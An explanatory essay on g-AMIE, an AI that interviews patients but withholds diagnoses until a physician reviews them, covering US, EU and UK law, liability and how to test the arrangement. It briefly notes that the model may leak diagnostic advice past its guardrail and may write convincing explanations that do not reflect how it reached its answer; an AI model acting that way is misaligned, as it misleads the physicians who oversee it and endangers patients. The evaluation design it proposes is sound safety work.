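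On the present evidence, withholding the diagnosis seems better if a physician can review the case and contact the patient within hours, because the patient loses little time and gets an answer that a physician has checked. If the appointment is days away, the clinic could have a physician approve a short message soon after the interview, as g-AMIE's design allows. Amy would then know well before her appointment that cancer was unlikely, why she needed the camera examination, and when to go to hospital instead of waiting.

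## Who is responsible, and what does the law allow?

In the United States, withholding advice from patients only partly keeps an AI interviewer like g-AMIE outside medical-device law. Device law depends mainly on what the software is for, and g-AMIE is for diagnosis, even though the patient does not hear the diagnosis from the software. The restriction fits state licensing law better, because that law governs who diagnoses and treats patients.

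### When software is a medical device in the US

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, a device includes any product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". That wording could cover both the interview and the note to the physician. But in December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act narrowed the definition by exempting some software that supports clinicians.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

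- **Inputs.** It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns from sensors.
- **Medical information.** It displays, analyses or prints information such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- **Recommendations to a professional.** It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing their judgement.
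- **Independent review.** It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software intended for diagnosis that fails any of these conditions remains a device. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) sets out what its maker must do, which depends on the risk class. General rules on registration, quality control, labelling and reporting problems apply even to the lowest class. Most products in the middle class also require a notification to the FDA before they go on sale, and those in the highest class need its approval.

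The guidance gives the FDA's view of the law and does not bind the agency or the public. The US health secretary can withdraw the exemption from a type of software by formally finding that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

A single product can contain both exempt and regulated functions, so g-AMIE's interview and its proposals to the physician have to be considered separately.

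### The patient interview

The FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device, because the exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. If g-AMIE told Amy that she probably had an ulcer, that part of the product could not qualify for the exemption. Withholding such advice and only asking questions lets g-AMIE's maker argue that all the recommendations go to the physician.

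This argument would probably still hold if the interviewer occasionally gave a diagnosis, because the definition depends on intended use. But a company that knew its interviewer often gave diagnoses would find it harder to argue that it didn't intend them.

Even an AI interviewer that never gives individualised advice is not clearly exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA lists several kinds of patient software that it does not consider devices, including simple tools for recording health information and products that help patients describe a possible medical condition to a professional. The back-pain questionnaire agent and Symptio resemble these because they collect a history without forming a diagnosis. g-AMIE is a harder case because it chooses its questions by testing possible diagnoses, whereas the FDA's own examples are symptom diaries and video links. In the same policy,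 the FDA explains that patient-education software is not a device partly because it does not perform "any clinical assessment", and choosing a question to distinguish an ulcer from gallstones is arguably such an assessment.

A developer could plausibly reply that the interview only collects information for a recommendation to a physician, so it should be exempt if the recommendation is. But none of the examples in the 2026 guidance is a chatbot that interviews patients and withholds its conclusions. In that guidance, the FDA says it will keep to its existing policies on software for patients and add examples as the technology develops.

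Some of those policies are lenient even towards software that gives patients advice. The FDA publishes a list of functions that may count as devices but pose so little risk that it does not intend to enforce the rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. One entry covers software that uses a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. A simple symptom checker could therefore tell Amy that she might have an ulcer without the FDA objecting, so withholding the diagnosis is not the only way to avoid active regulation.

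Relying on this for a system like g-AMIE would be risky. At least part of the list dates from 2016, and it describes checklists and questionnaires. A language model that holds an open conversation and suggests cancer as a possible diagnosis is a different product, and the FDA could decide to enforce the rules without a change in the law.

Another entry on the list covers questionnaires that recommend the most suitable type of health care facility. A fixed message that sends patients with certain danger signs to an emergency department is similar. US device law is therefore probably a weak reason for an interviewer to stay silent when a patient like Amy reports signs of bleeding.

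### The diagnosis proposed to the physician

g-AMIE's note has a better claim to the exemption. The system works from text, and under the 2026 guidance a single blood pressure reading is medical information, not a sensor pattern. That would change if patients sent photographs of a rash for the model to interpret, or readings from a continuous glucose monitor. Even an ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

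In an FDA example very close to g-AMIE's Assessment, software offers a professional a differential diagnosis based on the patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The professional then reviews, revises and finalises it. Ranked lists of tests and lists of possible next steps can also qualify.

The rules are less clear when the software names only one diagnosis. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options (FDA Law Blog, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, said the FDA had added limits that the statute arguably didn't support (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

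The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) connects the change to the US administration's emphasis on deregulation and innovation. FDA Law Blog calls the new position "a bit confusing", and both versions say that software giving a specific diagnostic output fails the condition. A product that names a single diagnosis may therefore still be a device against which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. On 29 January the agency reissued the guidance with a minor correction, deleting a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

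The condition on independent review is probably the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling explain, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm and what data it relied on. The professional should also see which information about the patient is missing. g-AMIE's transcript, its "N/A" entries and the reasoning in its Assessment help with this.

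One of the FDA's examples shows how much more a developer may have to disclose. A program reads a patient's records and suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer tells physicians that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and gives them a summary of the program's performance. The program still fails the condition because physicians can't tell which information it used, whether the developer tested it on separate data or which facts most influenced its recommendation.

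The developer of a system built on Gemini would have to describe a general-purpose model in similar detail. g-AMIE writes out reasons for its diagnosis, but a language model can produce a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. The FDA has not settled whether such an explanation counts as the "basis" the physician must be able to review. The agency also recommends avoiding information overload, which g-AMIE's long notes could cause.

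Even if the developer meets this condition and enables the physician to check the basis, the review may not work, because the physician may not check it. The trials in which doctors accepted planted errors suggest that this matters.

### Urgent cases lose the exemption

The FDA does not exempt software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. It adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. For example, software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain can qualify for the FDA's leniency, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury cannot. An alarm that warns a professional of a possible stroke or sepsis is also a device.

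g-AMIE's ordinary note might be exempt from regulation, but an alert that moved Amy's case to the front of the queue because she might be bleeding could be a regulated function. A developer could therefore avoid regulation by leaving out the alert, which would make the service less safe. Regulating such an alert still seems reasonable, since a patient could be seriously harmed if it failed. But a clinic should not take a product's exempt status as a sign that it handles emergencies well.

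### State law on licences and disclosure

The restriction on advice makes its most obvious difference under state licensing law. States reserve the practice of medicine for licensed people, and California makes it an offence to diagnose or treat an illness without a licence. Medical assistants and paper forms already collect histories, so an AI interviewer that leaves every conclusion to a physician fits these laws fairly well. A chatbot that gives patients individual diagnoses fits them less well, though legislators wrote most of these laws for people, and how they apply to software is often unclear.

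California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic, hospital or physician's office produces with generative AI. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. The law exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

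For a system like g-AMIE, the interview would probably need the notice, because the patient sees the system's replies before any professional does, but the message sent after the physician's review would not. Amy might therefore never learn that software had drafted her diagnosis. That may be acceptable if the physician has considered the message properly, but the quality of the review matters more when Amy has no warning to read the message sceptically.

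California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a licensed person is providing the care or advice. The law covers advertising and what the system says in use, and professional licensing boards can enforce it. An AI interviewer should therefore not call itself a doctor or a nurse. Vague wording can also mislead patients. If a chatbot tells Amy "we will review your case", she may think she is already talking to clinic staff.

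### The EU and the UK

The European Union has no close equivalent of the US exemption for software that supports clinicians. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is a device. It is normally in class IIa, the lower of the two middle risk classes, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent body must assess products in these classes before they go on sale. Having a physician review the output and giving the patient no individualised diagnostic advice may reduce the risk, but g-AMIE still has a diagnostic purpose.

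A device that needs this independent assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The developer must then manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must help overseers remain aware of automation bias, which goes further than requiring a signature. Clinics must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

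These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients. The device rules already apply, so diagnostic software is still regulated during the delay.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device, even if a clinician makes the final decision. British law still rests on older European rules, which can put such software in the lowest risk class and let manufacturers certify it themselves. The agency has said it wants stricter classification, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

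### Is the AI like a nurse practitioner?

Vedadi and colleagues describe three arrangements under which nurse practitioners and physician assistants work. In independent practice, the clinician works without a physician and answers to a nursing or medical board. In collaborative practice, the clinician and a physician sign an agreement on what the clinician may do, and the physician may audit some charts or prescriptions. In direct supervision, the physician delegates specific tasks and follows the work more closely. For nurse practitioners, the possible arrangements often depend on state law, which varies widely across the US.

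Vedadi and colleagues consider g-AMIE closest to collaborative practice, because its scope is limited to history-taking. But the comparison makes g-AMIE look more independent than it is. A nurse practitioner in a collaborative practice can usually diagnose a patient and start treatment that day, and the physician may later check only a sample of cases. With g-AMIE, a physician must approve every case before the patient receives any individualised diagnostic advice.

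The comparison also fails on accountability. A nurse practitioner can be sued, can have their licence suspended by a board and can refuse to work under unsafe conditions, none of which applies to a language model. A human colleague who shares responsibility with the overseeing physician also has reason to be careful, but with g-AMIE only the physician could lose a licence over the decision.

Supervision also teaches the physician how far to trust a colleague. After a year of working together, a doctor may know that one physician assistant is excellent with children but tends to miss drug interactions. Physicians could learn an AI's weaknesses too, but the developer might replace the model overnight, and that knowledge might no longer apply. Supervising doctors in training is also meant to help them improve. Correcting a g-AMIE note improves only that note, unless someone sends the correction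 to the developer and the developer acts on it.

Scale is another difference. A physician assistant who forgets to ask about painkillers puts their own patients at risk, but a model with the same weakness may repeat the omission in every clinic that uses it. An overseeing physician sees only a few of those cases and may think each one is isolated.

### Does a signature make the physician answerable?

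g-AMIE's design makes the overseeing physician accountable, but courts decide who pays for a mistake, and there is little case law on generative AI in medicine. In a US malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused harm. By signing, the physician doesn't guarantee that every word is right. But a physician who approved a message after a glance could hardly use the glance as a defence.

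Whether a physician is at fault can depend heavily on what they were able to see, as two omissions in Amy's case show. The note left out her ibuprofen, but the transcript mentioned it. If she had kept taking it and bled, her lawyer could argue that a careful physician would have found it in the transcript and told her to stop. Neither the note nor the transcript mentioned her black stools, so it would be harder to blame the physician for missing them, though the physician could still be at fault for not phoning a patient who might be bleeding.

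The clinic can also be liable. Employers are usually liable for their staff's negligence, and a clinic may itself be at fault if it allows too little time for reviews or leaves urgent cases unread overnight. A clinic still has a duty to patients who report an emergency in its chat, even if its AI is not allowed to give advice.

Patients could also sue the developer over a defective product or inadequate warnings. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product in such cases. A developer would probably also argue that the physician was there to catch the software's errors. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, and member states must apply the directive to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A developer's contract may also require the clinic to cover the cost of claims.

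The case for holding the physician responsible is that it protects patients. Amy would have a named, insured professional who owed her a duty of care, and she would not have to find out which part of a model had failed. A physician whose licence is at stake also has a strong reason to check the draft and reject it if it is unsafe.

The opposing view is that the physician's signature shifts blame to someone with little control. The physician did not choose the model, write its instructions or ask the questions, and in the g-AMIE study could not phone the patient. The volume of cases makes this worse. In six hours, a physician could complete 30 reviews of 12 minutes each, or 6,600 in a year of 220 working days. Suppose that 2% of the drafts contain a harmful error and the physician catches two-thirds of those (all these numbers are invented). The physician would still sign 44 drafts a year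 containing harmful errors that the software introduced.

Both views can be right, because the physician's responsibility can protect patients even when it is unfair to the physician. It seems most reasonable to hold each party liable for what it controls. The physician should answer for errors that a careful reader would have found with the material and time available. The clinic should answer for the workload and for how quickly someone reads urgent cases. The developer should answer for weaknesses that recur across many patients, because only the developer is likely to notice them and able to repair them. Courts may not divide responsibility this way. A clinic could come closer to this division by writing these duties into its contract with the developer and by giving physicians the power to phone patients and to stop using the software.

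### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried a different arrangement, in which the software makes the decision. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for common long-term conditions. The AI asks patients about their health and medicines, then approves the renewal or refers the patient to a clinician. The pilot excludes controlled drugs. Utah could permit this because a state programme temporarily relaxes state rules for companies testing AI, but a state cannot waive federal device law.

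Under the announced plan, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they go to a pharmacy. After that, the AI can approve renewals without a physician signing each one, a stage that g-AMIE's design does not include.

Renewing a prescription is also a much narrower task than making a new diagnosis. When a patient asks to renew a blood pressure medicine, a clinician has already diagnosed the condition and chosen the drug. The AI mainly has to check whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe to continue. The pilot therefore offers little support for letting software decide what is causing Amy's stomach pain.

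It is more useful as an example of assigning liability. Doctronic said it had malpractice insurance covering the AI's decisions. A patient harmed by an unsupervised renewal could then claim against an insured company, and no physician would be held responsible for a decision they never saw. A developer of a system like g-AMIE could take out similar insurance for errors in the interview, such as a question the system failed to ask, while the physician remained responsible for the review.

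## What evidence would show that the restriction works in practice?

The published studies are too small to show how often a system like g-AMIE harms patients, and most of them measured something other than harm. The claim that the arrangement is safe consists of five smaller claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Measurement | Comparison | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model withholds advice | Share of conversations containing individualised advice | Trained clinicians under the same rule, and the same model without its guardrail agent | The study cannot rule out explicit advice in more than 1 in 1,000 conversations |
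| It recognises emergencies | Share of emergencies that lead to a warning or a handover before the chat ends, and the number of false alarms | A triage nurse with the same cases | It misses more emergencies than the nurse |
| The history is complete and true | Important facts that are missing or wrong | A clinician's history of the same patient | It contains more dangerous errors than the clinician's |
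| The physician catches what is wrong | Share of planted errors corrected, and of good drafts made worse | The unedited drafts | The reviewed drafts are no safer than the originals |
| Patients end no worse off | Missed diagnoses, emergency admissions, deaths and distress | Usual care, by random assignment | The trial cannot rule out an increase in harm above a limit set beforehand |

A clinic should choose its own thresholds before the study starts, because people who have already seen a failure rate tend to find reasons to accept it.

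A service could pass the first four tests and fail the last. For example, Amy's interview, note and review might all be good, but she could still bleed at home if the message took three days to arrive. The last test can't replace the others, because a trial that found more harm among g-AMIE's patients would not show which part of the service to fix.

### What a clean record proves

g-AMIE never "definitely" gave advice in 60 consultations, and no supervisor in Boston stopped any of the 100 completed chats. Neither result means that the true rate is zero. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, independently each time, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, known as the 95% upper limit. It works out at roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of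 three.

The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 5% for the 60 scenarios and 3% for the 100 patients. It takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 1,000 conversations. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4,700.

The Boston study took about eight months to complete 100 chats at one practice, even though it offered patients $25, and later $50, to take part. At that pace, 3,000 chats would take one practice about 20 years, so a study of that size would need many clinics.

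The rule of three also assumes that raters notice every failure. If they spot only half, the upper limit doubles, to 10% for 60 scenarios. Repeating the same cases adds less evidence than it seems to, because the results are not independent. Running 60 scenarios 50 times each produces 3,000 conversations, but they would all miss a flaw that affects only pregnant patients if none of the scenarios involved pregnancy.

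The count must also include only cases in which the failure could have happened. The 100 Boston chats can't show how often emergencies are missed, because none of those patients needed emergency care. If 1% of patients had an emergency (an invented figure), 3,000 conversations would include about 30 emergencies. Recognising all 30 would still leave an upper limit of about 10% on the share missed.

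### Errors that remain after review

In another invented example, 1% of drafts contain a dangerous error and physicians catch 60% of those errors. Of every 1,000 patients, ten have a dangerous draft. Physicians catch the error for six of them, and the other four receive it with a doctor's approval. The share of patients who still receive a dangerous error is *e* × (1 − *c*), where *e* is the share of drafts with such an error and *c* is the share of those errors that physicians catch.

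A clinic with 250 interviews a week would send out one dangerous error a week on average, and might not find out until the patient came back. The rate would fall to one patient in 1,000 if physicians caught 90% of the errors, or if the software made a dangerous error in only one draft in 400.

A second reviewer could help. Vedadi and colleagues point out that in radiology, having several people read an image improves accuracy but makes the work considerably more demanding. If a second physician caught 60% of the errors the first missed, the four patients in 1,000 would fall to 1.6. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an error that looks sensible to one doctor is likely to look sensible to another.

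Whether four in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how often usual care leads to equally dangerous errors. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that physicians in ordinary consultations frequently miss key parts of a history and often interrupt patients within seconds. The reviewed system would be safer than usual care if usual care sent six patients in 1,000 away with such an error, but more dangerous if it sent away only two.

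### Testing whether the model withholds advice

A test of the restriction needs patients who press for answers. Scripts could have actors ask for a diagnosis several times and object when the interviewer refuses. Some actors should ask only for reassurance, with lines such as "just tell me it isn't cancer", because the guardrail agent can easily miss reassurance. Later tests should include real patients, who may press in ways the scriptwriters did not expect.

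Several raters should judge each conversation, with a written procedure for settling disagreements. The Boston study used two such procedures for other judgements. To rate the quality of each chat, the researchers took the middle rating from three physicians who had not supervised it. To rate AMIE's diagnostic accuracy, two physicians judged each case separately, then discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

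Taking the middle of three ratings works well for a quality such as empathy but badly for rare failures. If one rater notices a piece of advice that the other two overlooked, the middle rating will be "no advice". A panel should reread the passage whenever any rater reports individualised advice. The study should publish the panel's verdicts and how often the original raters disagreed.

Raters also can't tell what a patient inferred from the questions. Researchers could ask patients straight after the interview what they think is wrong and what they intend to do about it, and ask the same of patients who had answered a fixed checklist. If g-AMIE's patients named its leading diagnosis much more often than the checklist group did, its questions would probably be revealing the diagnosis. And if some of them had decided to stop a medicine because of the chat, the restriction would have failed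 in its purpose, even if everything g-AMIE said followed the rule.

### Testing emergencies and histories

Emergencies are rare in ordinary clinics, so a test has to include more of them than a clinic would see. With 60 different emergencies and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 5%. Some of the emergencies should become apparent only late in the conversation, as Amy's did. Researchers should mix the emergencies with ordinary complaints, so that a system that sends everyone to hospital also fails. A warning that appears only in the physician's note should count as a miss if the physician might not read it until the next morning.

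A history taken from an actor is easy to check because the script contains the true answers, but real patients have no script. The Boston physicians who rated AMIE's histories worked from the conversations, so they could notice a missing question but not a patient's wrong answer about a medicine.

A stronger test would have a clinician also interview a sample of the patients, without seeing the software's history. Half of them should see the clinician first, because people often remember more in a second interview. Researchers could then check both histories against pharmacy and hospital records, since the clinician's will contain mistakes too.

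### Planting errors in the review queue

The trials in which doctors accepted wrong AI advice did not use g-AMIE's cockpit. To measure how well its review works, researchers would have to add notes with known errors to the queue and count how many the physicians correct. The errors should differ in what a reviewer must do to catch them:

- A false statement, such as "no abdominal pain", which the transcript contradicts.
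- An omission from the note, such as Amy's ibuprofen, which the reviewer can find in the transcript.
- A question that the interviewer never asked, where the right response is to contact the patient.
- A routine plan for a patient who needs urgent care.

An overall catch rate could hide a serious weakness, because physicians might correct nearly all the false statements but almost never notice that the AI failed to ask a necessary question. The review queue also needs notes without planted errors, to show how often reviewers make a good draft worse.

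If half the notes in a test contain planted errors, reviewers will soon learn to expect them, so the share should be closer to what they would see at work. A lower share means more reviews. If 2% of notes contain planted errors, physicians must review 5,000 notes to encounter 100 faulty ones, which takes 1,000 hours at 12 minutes each (invented figures). If they caught 60 of the 100, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

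In a working clinic, the planted cases should belong to fictional patients, and the software should block their messages from being sent. Putting errors into real patients' notes would endanger any patient whose reviewer missed them.

Vedadi and colleagues expect their results to be a lower bound on what such a system can achieve, partly because they did not train the reviewers. However, their simulation did not include the interruptions and queue of waiting cases of a full clinic day, and reviewers might do worse under that pressure. Physicians may also check less carefully after approving hundreds of good notes. A study should measure the catch rate in the first week and again after several months of ordinary work.

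The patients should also resemble those in a normal clinic. The g-AMIE study favoured hard cases. The Boston practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during its study, but only 100 patients completed a chat. A later study should include more of the people the Boston study left out, such as those who have only a phone, speak little English or have several complaints at once.

### Comparing patients with usual care

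To find out whether patients end up worse off, researchers would have to randomly assign some to the new service and others to the care they would otherwise receive, including the usual wait. The Boston study had no such comparison group.

Rare harms require large trials. Suppose that a missed diagnosis seriously harms 4 in 1,000 patients under usual care, and that the trial must rule out an increase of more than 2 in 1,000. If the two services are equally safe, a standard formula for an 80% chance of success gives the number of patients needed in each group as about

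15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the rate of harm and *d* is the largest acceptable increase. With *p* = 0.004 and *d* = 0.002, this comes to about 15,600 patients per group. A more common outcome needs far fewer. If 5% of patients make an unplanned emergency visit and the trial must rule out an increase of more than two percentage points, about 1,900 per group would be enough. But fewer emergency visits do not always mean better care, because a wrongly reassured patient also stays at home.

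Follow-up has to last long enough for missed diagnoses to appear. The eight weeks allowed in Boston would probably reveal a bleeding ulcer, but a slow-growing cancer could take much longer to find. A trial could check at eight weeks and again after a year, using hospital records and cancer registries to include patients who sought care elsewhere. It should look for disease equally thoroughly in both groups, or the group with more tests will seem to have more disease.

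The people judging the outcomes should not know which service each patient used, but this is hard to arrange. In Boston, Gemini put AMIE's plans and the clinicians' plans into the same format, and the researchers cut each pair of diagnosis lists to equal length. Evaluators still guessed the source in 84% of cases, and guessed correctly in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore right, although Brodeur and colleagues present this as successful blinding.

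Comparing g-AMIE with usual care would test the whole service rather than the restriction alone. g-AMIE could perform better because it asks good questions, even if withholding the diagnosis didn't benefit patients. Testing the restriction itself would require a third group of patients who talk to the same interviewer but hear its suspected diagnoses immediately. That group would need a physician on the call, as in Boston, and the g-AMIE group should have the same supervision so that only the restriction differs.

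### From simulation to routine use

Google Research calls the Boston study, which followed work in simulated settings, a "crucial milestone in our evidence roadmap". But Google has not published a comparable study of g-AMIE, the version with the restriction.

Testing g-AMIE could begin with thousands of simulated conversations, which cost little and can expose obvious leaks of diagnostic advice. Tests with actors who press for a diagnosis would follow. TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for reporting health research that uses large language models, suits this stage, and Brodeur and colleagues followed it for their clinic study.

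Developers of medical AI often then run a system on real cases without letting anyone act on its output. An AI interviewer can't be tested this way, because its questions change the conversation. But the guardrail agent could check a clinic's existing chats between staff and patients, and the note agent could write notes from those chats that nobody uses.

The first interviews with real patients should have live supervision. The Boston team paused recruitment after ten patients while staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts. They found no need to change the protocol and continued. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for small early studies in live care, fits this stage. It covers how researchers trained the clinicians, how often clinicians disagreed with the software, what went wrong and what changed during the study. A comparison group is optional. That is reasonable when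 the aim is to find faults, but a study without one cannot show whether patients are better or worse off than with usual care.

A randomised trial comes next. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers should explain how the software's output contributed to decisions and where this departed from the plan. They should also report any analysis of the software's errors, or justify not doing one. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers the protocol written before the trial. Following these checklists makes a trial easier to judge, but a trial too small to detect serious harm could still satisfy every item.

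After the trial, clinics would have to keep testing. A service with 50,000 interviews a year could have raters read a random 1,000 of them. If the raters found no individualised advice, the upper limit on the share of interviews containing it would be about 0.3%. Random sampling is necessary because patients are unlikely to complain about advice they were glad to receive. Staff should also examine every interview that came before an emergency admission, and decide in advance which findings would lead them to suspend the service.

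### Retesting after a model change

A system can change during a study. AMIE had become slow after 50 chats in Boston, so the team switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected performance to drop only minimally, and their main results combine both versions. If the versions count as separate systems, each has only about 50 chats without a safety stop, and the upper limit on the rate of safety stops is 6% for each instead of 3%.

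Changing the model is defensible in an early study, where the aim is to find and fix problems, but in a randomised trial it would make the result hard to interpret. CONSORT-AI (Liu et al.) therefore requires researchers to state which version they used, whether earlier studies tested the same one, and what changed during the trial. It also warns that even small or unintentional software changes could seriously affect safety, and recommends recording changes by version and monitoring the system after release.

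A developer that replaced the model behind g-AMIE would have to repeat the tests of withholding, emergencies and histories, because that model writes every question, checks every reply and drafts every note. It would also have to repeat the planted-error test, because a new model might make fewer but more convincing errors, and the physicians would start out trusting it as they had learned to trust the old one. Smaller changes need less testing. New instructions for the note agent call for tests of the notes and the review, while a new screen layout mainly affects the review.

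Researchers can give the old and new models the same part of an old transcript, up to a difficult question, and compare their next replies. They can't replay a whole interview, because the new model may ask different questions and get different answers. Researchers therefore need about 3,000 new conversations to support a claim that the new model fails in less than one in 1,000. If three raters each spent five minutes on every conversation, they would need 750 hours in total. To reduce this, a model from a different developer could screen the conversations, and people could read all those it flagged and a random sample of the rest.

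Repeating the randomised trial after every update would be impractical, since a trial with a year of follow-up might finish after the developer had retired the model. As a compromise, the clinic could reasonably rely on the earlier trial if the new version does at least as well as the old one on the first four tests. It could then introduce the new version to a small share of patients under live supervision and keep the old version available. This assumes that good scores on those tests mean less harm to patients. The original trial could check that assumption by recording whether patients with poor histories or careless reviews later did worse.
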